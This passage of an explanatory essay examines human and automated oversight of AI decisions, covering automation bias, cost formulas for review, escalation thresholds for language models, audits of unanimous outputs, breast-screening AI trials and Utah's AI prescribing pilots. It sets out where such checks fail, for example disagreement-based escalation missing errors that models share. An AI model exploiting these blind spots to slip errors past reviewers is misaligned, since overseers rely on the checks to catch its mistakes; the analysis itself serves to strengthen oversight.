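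Having radiologists judge a scan before seeing the AI's recommendation evidently gave little protection against wrong advice when they could still change their minds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment that used deliberately wrong recommendations. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed it in 36.1% of 180 readings. When they recorded their own reading first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI in 33.9% of 180 readings. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

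A reviewer's initial judgment remains useful if the organisation keeps it. A recruiter could record her verdict before seeing the model's, and the employer could send any disagreement to a second recruiter instead of letting the first revise her answer. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has a good record of outperforming either alone. Making an independent judgment takes the recruiter longer than approving a recommendation, because she has to assess every applicant herself.

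### What else changes the catch rate

**Experience and training.** Experienced reviewers usually follow wrong AI advice less often, but they still follow it. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in the experiment on the order of judgment, when radiologists saw wrong advice first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%. The Pakistani physicians' 20 hours of AI training did not prevent a large drop either, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring study, taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand was associated with a 13% increase in choices that ran against racial stereotypes. This result is only suggestive because the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

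**Time and fatigue.** Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists still followed at least a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, so ample time alone does not ensure that reviewers catch wrong advice. The hiring study allowed about a minute per qualified CV to imitate real screening, but did not test whether more time would help. Neither study tested a full day of approvals. The physicians assessed six cases and the hiring participants completed four rounds, so most of them were probably less tired than a recruiter reviewing her 200th file. Catch rates could be considerably lower in long sessions.

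More advice also takes longer to check. In the Nottingham experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing to 34 seconds when it marked four or more places. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. That would make a long legal opinion riskier to review than a filing date.

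Errors planted in experiments are far more common than most real ones. The advice was wrong on 30% of the test images in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and on half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received faulty recommendations. Frequent errors may make people more careful, whereas a reviewer who agrees with 50 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. The disease itself can also be unrealistically common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study designed around the concern that radiologists read differently when cancer is common. It used one cancer for every healthy case, but in real screening only a small fraction of examinations show cancer. Experiments with so many errors or cancers can show that automation bias exists, but they are a poor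 guide to the share of errors that reviewers would catch in an ordinary clinic.

Evidence that the model lacked helps only if the reviewer uses it well. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm. Additional information about the cases helped to predict the decisions of the judges who outperformed it, but not those of the less successful judges. This suggests that the better judges were responding to relevant facts, while the others may have been distracted by irrelevant ones. Giving a recruiter the whole file, or the applicant's phone number, therefore does not guarantee that she will catch more errors.

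Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. In the experiment with wrong recommendations, they cut the share of readings in which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8%, AuntMinnieEurope reports. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, however, explanations made no significant difference on average. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, people deferred much more to wrong diagnoses when they saw the ranked list, perhaps because a list of five options can look complete.

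*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, used a panel of models to direct the reviewer's attention. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of physicians without the warnings. This is promising for escalation, where a person reviews cases on which AI outputs disagree. But an error that researchers insert into one model's answer is probably easier for other models to spot than one they would all have made. If the models share an error, the light could be green, and the reviewer might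 then look less carefully than without it.

### Does required oversight make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green drew on earlier experiments of this kind to assess 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that most of them rely on people to recognise and correct bad recommendations, which people generally can't do. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person remains in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision instead of on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

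The European experiment supports his view that oversight can give false reassurance. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Participants in follow-up interviews said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so better training might not lead them to challenge a biased system their employer favoured.

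Defenders of review can answer that these faults come from badly designed review. Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable, and the results on heatmaps and traffic lights show that catch rates can change substantially. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors may also be well worth having if the alternative is no check, provided that the reviewer seldom overturns correct recommendations.

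Green's proposal is compatible with this answer. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before they adopt the system. He does not want them simply to remove the human reviewer. The remaining disagreement is about whether the institution must show that review works, as Green proposes, or critics must show that it doesn't, as happens under a bare oversight requirement.

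An employer could produce some of that evidence by planting wrong AI recommendations among the files its recruiters review. It would mix past applications with known outcomes into the ordinary files, attach wrong recommendations to some and right ones to others, and make sure that no real applicant was affected. The right recommendations are needed because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. If recruiters caught about half of 100 planted errors, the margin of error for the catch rate would be about ten percentage points either way.

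## Choosing a check for a decision that cannot be undone

A catch rate shows what share of a model's errors a check removes, but not whether the check is worth having. That also depends on what an error costs, what the check costs, and how much harm it does by overturning correct recommendations. Let

- $p$ be the chance that the recommendation is wrong,
- $d$ the check's catch rate,
- $L$ the loss if a wrong recommendation takes effect,
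- $f$ the check's wrongful override rate,
- $M$ the loss from overturning a right recommendation, and
- $c$ the cost of the check, including any delay.

The check is worth having if the loss it prevents, minus the loss it causes, exceeds its cost:

$$p\,d\,L-(1-p)\,f\,M>c$$

The table applies this to human review of two decisions, with invented figures in dollars.

| | Hard to undo | Easy to undo |
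|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, $p$ | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate, $d$ | 60% | 60% |
| Loss from an error, $L$ | 100,000 | 500 |
| Wrongful override rate, $f$ | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from a wrongful override, $M$ | 20,000 | 500 |
| Cost of review, $c$ | 100 | 100 |
| Loss prevented, $pdL$ | 3,000 | 15 |
| Loss caused, $(1-p)fM$ | 380 | 9.50 |
| **Net gain per case** | **2,520** | **−94.50** |

The same reviewer is well worth her cost in the first column but not in the second. In the first, she would only have to catch about 10% of the errors for the review to break even, so the employer doesn't need a precise estimate of her catch rate. But if the model were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, she would prevent an expected loss of 300 and cause an expected loss of 398, so review would do more harm than good even if it were free.

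A second AI run that catches a tenth of the errors would cut the expected loss in the first column from 5,000 to 4,500. It costs a few cents, so it is worth running if it rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it leaves 90% of the risk. Human review would then still gain about 2,200 per case if the reviewer caught 60% of the remaining errors.

The formula does not specify whose losses count. An employer that counted only its own would put the loss from a wrongful rejection close to zero whenever another good candidate took the job, and would conclude that review is pointless. $L$ must include the applicant's loss if the check is meant to protect her.

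### When a model should pass a case to a person

Applying the formula to the average case gives one answer for every case, but some cases are much riskier than others. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out when a program that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), the program should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining.

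*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. If an error costs $L$ and a person's time costs $c$, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least $1-c/L$. When an error costs four times as much as a review, that threshold is 75%. It rises to 99.9% with the invented figures for the decision that is hard to undo.

This assumes that the person always gets the case right. For a fallible reviewer, rearranging the earlier formula shows that a case should go to her when

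$$p>\frac{c+fM}{dL+fM}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of error in that particular case. The threshold is 0.83% in the first column of the table and 35% in the second. At 0.83%, a case can skip review only if the model's answer is at least about 99.2% likely to be correct.

$p$ is hard to estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Language models' estimates are often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases with recorded human decisions, such as loan applications, and let them act or escalate. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because underestimates of up to 38 percentage points on loans offset overestimates of up to 27 on content moderation.

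The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when told that a prediction was about 53% likely to be correct, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at about 91%. Stating how serious an error would be and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Even so, an organisation should probably set the escalation threshold itself, using error rates from its own past cases.

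Many organisations will struggle to put a figure on the harm of a missed cancer or a lost career. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives that don't require one. A hospital could set the highest error rate it will tolerate among unreviewed cases and let the software decide as many cases as it can within that limit. Or it could set the number of cases its doctors have time to review and choose the ones that leave the fewest errors among the rest. They prove that both alternatives, like Chow's rule, lead to a policy of ranking cases by expected loss and referring those above a cut-off.

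### What waiting is worth

A check before an irreversible step also delays the step. In 1974, two economists showed that such a delay can be valuable in itself, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that someone can develop now or later but can never restore. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the uncertain future benefits of preserving and developing it. If the owner will learn the true benefits before the later decision, keeping the choice open is worth

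$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(B_0,B_1)\bigr]-\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[B_0],\,\mathbb{E}[B_1]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing now based on averages. The difference is never negative.

Suppose a client has been offered $50,000 to settle a claim, and accepting is final. There is a 30% chance that a missing medical record supports her, in which case the claim is worth $120,000. Otherwise it is worth $10,000. Continuing is worth $43,000 on average, so a model that reads the file would be right to recommend settling today. But if the offer stays open for two weeks, her lawyer can get the record before she decides. She can then continue if the record supports her and settle for $50,000 if it doesn't, which is worth $71,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worth $21,000 more than settling today, minus the cost of the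 delay.

Waiting has no value if nobody can obtain the record. Fisher, writing about land, likewise argues that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Asking the model again every day for two weeks would not produce the record. There would also be no reason to wait if the client could withdraw from the settlement later, because she could accept now and still act on what the record showed.

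Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science. A patient may get worse while a specialist reviews her scan, and a filing deadline may pass while a lawyer thinks. Sometimes a smaller step can keep the choice open. A lawyer could file the claim before the deadline and withdraw it later, and an employer could delay its rejection emails until a recruiter has read the files. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives, and finds the idea implicit in American environmental statutes.

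### Escalating only the disagreements

An organisation that cannot review every case often uses disagreement between AI outputs as a substitute for $p$, acting on unanimous answers and escalating split ones to a person. As a result, nobody reviews the unanimous answers that are wrong. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), language models answered questions presented in eight different ways, and 18 to 22% of the answers that stayed the same across all eight were wrong.

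*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rates the severity of computer-network alerts using two simple statistical programs rather than language models. On 82,332 records, 57% of the system's errors occurred where the two programs agreed, so escalating only disagreements would have missed them. Strengthening one program raised its accuracy slightly, but disagreements fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and the share of errors that occurred where the programs agreed rose by almost two percentage points. The same happened, to a smaller degree, with hospital readmissions. These are small changes from a single comparison on each dataset, but they suggest that improving the models can make escalating disagreements less protective.

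The cases on which both programs agreed were not all equally safe. McDonnell and colleagues trained another program to rank cases by risk. With that ranking and enough staff to review 15% of cases, analysts would have seen 411 of the 448 alerts that both programs had wrongly rated normal. A hospital with many past cases could try something similar, although such a ranking might work less well for language models.

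*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to office work. Its first system decides which clinical trials belong in a review. Five copies of one model, with different roles such as strict regulator or permissive clinician, label each trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". If they disagree, another model questions them again, for up to three rounds. The system accepts a unanimous "yes" or "no" and sends everything else to a person.

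The researchers tested it on about 2,240 lung-cancer trials. Three human reviewers had judged 213 of them eligible. The last two columns, calculated from the reported rates, show the errors left after the person's review.

| Model | Accuracy, one copy | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, person settles disputes | Trials sent to the person | Eligible trials missed | Trials wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
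| DeepSeek | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 150 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 44 | 1 | 59 |
| Customised Gemma 4 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 25 | 6 | 55 |

Human review helped most with DeepSeek, whose copies disagreed most often. With Gemini, the person reviewed 44 trials, but about 60 errors remained, presumably nearly all in trials on which the copies agreed. A less accurate system can also be the better choice. DeepSeek missed 16 eligible trials and Gemini only one, so Gemini would be preferable if missing a trial were more than about four times as bad as including a wrong one.

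On a smaller set of 98 colorectal-cancer trials, two people who screened everything were right 91% of the time. The systems with human adjudication reached 96 to 97% and took 4 to 13% of the reviewers' time. But the two people screened the trials only once, and the 30 runs of each system reused the same person's rulings on disputed trials, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much human performance varies.

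Their second system, which copies results from published trials, had the same weakness. It marked 741 of 804 entries as high confidence, mainly because repeated attempts gave the same value. Of these, 71 were wrong, as were 43 of the 63 it flagged as doubtful. Ren and colleagues traced 50 of the 71 errors to poor source material, such as blurred graphs or several versions of a publication. A simple rule can send entries from such sources to a person even when the outputs agree.

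### A guarantee with conditions

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a mathematical guarantee for the cases that a model decides alone. The models judge which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. To estimate a model's confidence, the researchers prompt it up to five times, each time with different examples of human judgments, and average the probabilities it gives to each verdict. If a cheap model is not confident enough, the case passes to a stronger one. If the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

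The guarantee comes from how the researchers set the confidence threshold. Using about 500 cases with human verdicts, they start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper limit on how often the accepted AI verdicts differ from the human ones, and stop before that limit exceeds the target.

With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot answers, the system decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just above the 90% the method guarantees. Trusting GPT-4's own confidence without this calibration decided 95% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

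The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human judges, so in hiring that agreement would include any prejudice the recruiters share. It applies on average to the accepted cases, not to any one applicant. It also requires calibration cases from the same source as the new ones. The method still worked when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from chatbots absent from the calibration data, but a new kind of vacancy could be a bigger change.

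A target of 85 or 90% is also low for an irreversible decision. To guarantee 99% with the same confidence, an employer would need at least 230 accepted calibration cases with no disagreements.

### Auditing unanimous cases

An organisation can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong by having a person review a random sample of them. If a share $q$ of these answers is wrong and the auditor recognises every error she sees, the chance that $n$ audits reveal at least one error is $1-(1-q)^n$. For an error rate of 5%, this chance reaches 95% at 59 audits, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Real auditors miss errors, so the last column is calculated for an auditor who catches 60% of them.

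| Error rate among unanimous cases | Audits needed, perfect auditor | Audits needed, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

The auditor should judge each case without seeing the model's answer.

This many audits can detect a problem but can't measure the error rate precisely. One error in 59 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. Measuring a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 audits. With the invented figures for the hard-to-undo decision, an organisation should stop reviewing unanimous cases only if fewer than 0.83% of them are wrong. It would need about 360 audits without an error to be reasonably sure of that.

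The number of audits matters more than the percentage of cases audited. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems for testing AI, a senior expert settled disagreements between annotators, and senior reviewers also re-examined a random 5% of items every week without knowing who had done the original work. An employer with 200 unanimous verdicts a week could copy this, but 5% would be only ten audits a week, so reaching 59 would take six weeks.

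An audit protects the people whose cases it includes if it happens before the decision takes effect. For everyone else, it only shows how large a risk the organisation is taking. If the audits find many errors, the organisation can review all unanimous cases from then on, but it can't help the applicants it has already turned away.

### Four checks and the errors they share

The catch rate $d$ depends largely on how much a check has in common with the output it is checking.

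| Check | What it shares with the first output | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another run | Model, instructions and evidence | Slips that vary by chance | The model's biases and gaps, missing facts |
| Another model | Instructions, evidence and probably much training material | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors common to many models, missing facts |
| Lookup in an outside record | Little, unless the first output used the same record | Wrong or invented facts | Errors of judgment, mistakes in the record |
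| Person with separate evidence | Cases that are hard for people and models alike | Missing facts, errors of judgment | Errors she accepts because she saw the advice |

Running a model again may not reveal errors that it repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional answers to a question. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but their consistent errors were no rarer. A method that looks for variation between answers detected these consistent errors about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

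One check is to ask **another model**. Of the questions that one Qwen model got wrong in the same way every time, a larger Llama model also gave that wrong answer every time on only 9.6%. This is much more encouraging than most of the experiments on panels. But these were open questions with many possible wrong answers, unlike a choice between rejecting and interviewing an applicant. The figure also excludes questions on which the Llama model gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

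Checking an applicant's licence against the licensing register can reveal that a model misread it, no matter how many runs agree on the mistake. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable safeguard in materials science, where language models propose steps in a calculation and ordinary code checks each result against fixed rules. The checks caught all 53 faults that the researchers planted. With the checks off, 14 errors passed unnoticed. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so unfamiliar ones might be harder to catch.

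**A person with separate evidence.** A recruiter may call a former employer, or she may only reread the CV with the model's score in front of her. The cost formula should use the catch rate for the review she actually does.

An organisation that combines checks can't add their catch rates, because different checks may catch the same errors. If a second run catches ten of 100 errors and a second model catches 25, including eight of those ten, together they catch 27. A register lookup that catches only ten errors, the same number as the second run, would raise the total to 37 if the other two checks had missed all ten.

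## Trials and pilots in clinical care

Breast screening provides the closest real test of replacing one of two human checks with AI. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because two readers miss fewer cancers than one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Two radiologists first read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

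Double reading is closer to giving each reader a veto than to taking a majority vote, because one suspicious reader is enough to start a discussion of the scan. It is also expensive, and most of the scans read twice show no cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

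The AI in these studies is specialised software that scores how suspicious a mammogram looks, not a general language model.

### One radiologist instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

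The trial sent about 90% of scans to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but a radiologist still read every scan.

The main results appeared in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the recall and false-alarm rates for the first 80,033 women, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found in the full trial. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026.

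| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms (first 80,033 only) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, about what one would expect from dropping one of two readings on 90% of scans.

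Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that a removed reader might have caught. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer, reporting the journal's announcement, describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain a gap of 11 women. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that removing the second reader did not make screening much worse by this measure, but not that it made interval cancers rarer.

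Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and here the improvement was statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, since the AI group had about 74 more of those and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early was a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers alone, so harmless early growths can't account for the whole gain.

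The MASAI trial both removed the second radiologist and gave the first one the software's marks, so its results don't show how a lone radiologist would have done without the marks. A hospital that removed the second radiologist without adding the software would have no evidence from MASAI that this is safe.

### Two radiologists with AI

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read each scan. Eisemann and colleagues compared scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Each radiologist could choose, scan by scan, whether to use software from Vara, a company where some of the researchers work. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the software.

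The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" that activated only after the radiologist had judged a scan to be clear. If the software rated that scan highly suspicious, it showed the radiologist where to look again.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). But the study was not randomised, and the way radiologists used the software distorted the comparison. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the comparison group received more of the difficult scans. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this correction, the detection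 rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. The correction is reasonable and held up under several alternative methods, but more than half of the reported increase in detection depends on it.

The safety net provides more direct evidence. It issued warnings about 2,233 judgments that a scan was clear, and radiologists reversed 1,077 of them. Those reversals led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of those cases anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and learning how many of those women had cancer will take two to three years of follow-up.

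PRAIM also shows that finding more cancers can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Radiologists using AI found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never spread, in 1.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without AI. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Letting AI clear scans alone

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total. The AI group would still have found about 17% more cancers than the comparison group and recalled 15% fewer women. These results are hypothetical, because radiologists did read all of these scans.

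The same data allow a rough estimate of what that reading achieved. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. Human review therefore corrected 20 wrong recommendations and overturned 1,885 right ones. By the cost formula, it was worth having only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Counting the radiologists' time would raise that threshold, since reading all the scans twice takes about 3,400 hours at the average of 39 seconds per scan.

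The count of 20 cancers may understate what careful readers could find, though. Radiologists who could see the tag spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan marked as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one without a tag. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated normal, 1.8 times the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made readers less careful, but the difference could also reflect chance or how radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Neither count includes cancers that the software and both radiologists missed.

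In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results. A high enough AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist was concerned. This let researchers work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance, and both results were good enough to count as no worse than the standard reading by two radiologists. "AI alone" still included human review, because radiologists at the conference examined the scans it flagged.

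| Study | Human reading removed | Human reading that remained |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second radiologist on about 90% of scans | One radiologist on every scan, two on high-risk scans |
| PRAIM | None | Two radiologists, plus a consensus conference |
| PRAIM, calculated scenario | Both radiologists on 56.7% of scans, on paper only | Two radiologists on the other scans |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One or both radiologists, on paper only | Two radiologists, plus a consensus conference |

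*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme adopted AI-assisted double reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed.

These results are a good reason to run a trial in which AI clears the lowest-risk scans alone, but a hospital could not simply adopt the threshold from an earlier study. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software in Britain's NHS. On 115,973 past mammograms, using the software as the second reader would have cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting anyone's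 care. They had to reset the threshold because the new data differed from the old. If the software had already been clearing scans, it might have cleared too many before anyone noticed.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is letting AI systems take over some prescribing in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions.

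Software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions under an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label. The software checks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers her to a physician. It may renew only 192 listed medicines, which include blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances.

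The newest pilot goes further by letting software make the initial decision to treat. Nolla Health's system diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and other topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports the three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| | Approval before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Review of a sample |
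|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat stricter terms for pilots like Nolla's. Two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block treatment. In the last stage, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event at any point returns the pilot to full human review. The state also says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which fits its choice of acne creams.

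Physicians approved every renewal when the renewal pilot began, although Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing without human oversight. Physicians were still approving every renewal in April 2026, by which time 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board had signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer about current patients, but it does not settle the board's concern that the software would later authorise renewals on its own.

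The state has published few results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update about three months after launch. Doctronic rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate" in the cases where its software and a physician disagreed. Outside testers found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system. The update did not include how often the software and physicians agreed or the number of prescriptions, and the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

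Every prescription in these pilots carries a physician's name, even at stages when no physician reviews the case before the medicine goes out. The name gives the patient someone to contact, but it is not human review. For Doctronic, the state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber of such renewals. Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

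### What removing review in stages can reveal

Starting with full review is sensible because it protects the first patients and quickly exposes common faults. If the software mishandled one case in 20, physicians would almost certainly notice within the first 100 patients. Disagreements between physicians and the software also show the company which questions the software fails to ask.

The table shows the chance that a rare harm occurs at least once among the patients whose cases physicians review individually, assuming that physicians recognise the harm when it occurs.

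| Patients reviewed | Harm affecting 1 in 100 | Harm affecting 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 63% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 92% | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | Over 99.9% | 71% |

A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear before Nolla's pilot moves to sampling. After that, a 10% sample would miss any given error nine times out of ten. If the software made ten such errors among 10,000 patients, the sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them.

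The numbers are even smaller for any one medicine. Doctronic's first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one prescription for each item on its list. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance, but a rarely used medicine in a large group could still have very few cases. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

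Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a separate pilot for psychiatric renewals in which the software must agree with physicians more than 98% of the time over the first 250 cases and more than 99% over the next 1,000. If a careful physician would refuse 1.5% of requests, software that approved every request would agree with her 98.5% of the time and pass the first test without catching any unsafe renewals. Doctronic's agreement requires separate figures for approvals and refusals, which would at least show whether software ever refused a request.

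Physicians may also agree with the software because they have seen its recommendation first, and when they disagree, they aren't always right. In its proposal, Doctronic cites its own study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the software's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. When the two differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's answer 36.1% of the time.

Some errors leave no trace in the record that the physician reviews. If a patient forgets to mention a medicine, the software and the physician may both approve a dangerous combination. If what looks like acne is another skin disease, the patient may give up on the cream and see a dermatologist elsewhere, and the company will count her as a successful case. Doctronic is required to report only the adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". MASAI avoided this problem by counting the cancers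 that doctors diagnosed after screening had missed them and comparing the total with that in a randomly chosen group that had standard care. Utah could contact a sample of patients a few months later, including those who never came back, and compare them with patients whose physicians handled the renewal.

Review after the fact may be enough for an acne cream, but a patient who should no longer be taking a blood thinner might have a serious bleed before anyone reads her file.

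### Repeated runs have not replaced a clinician

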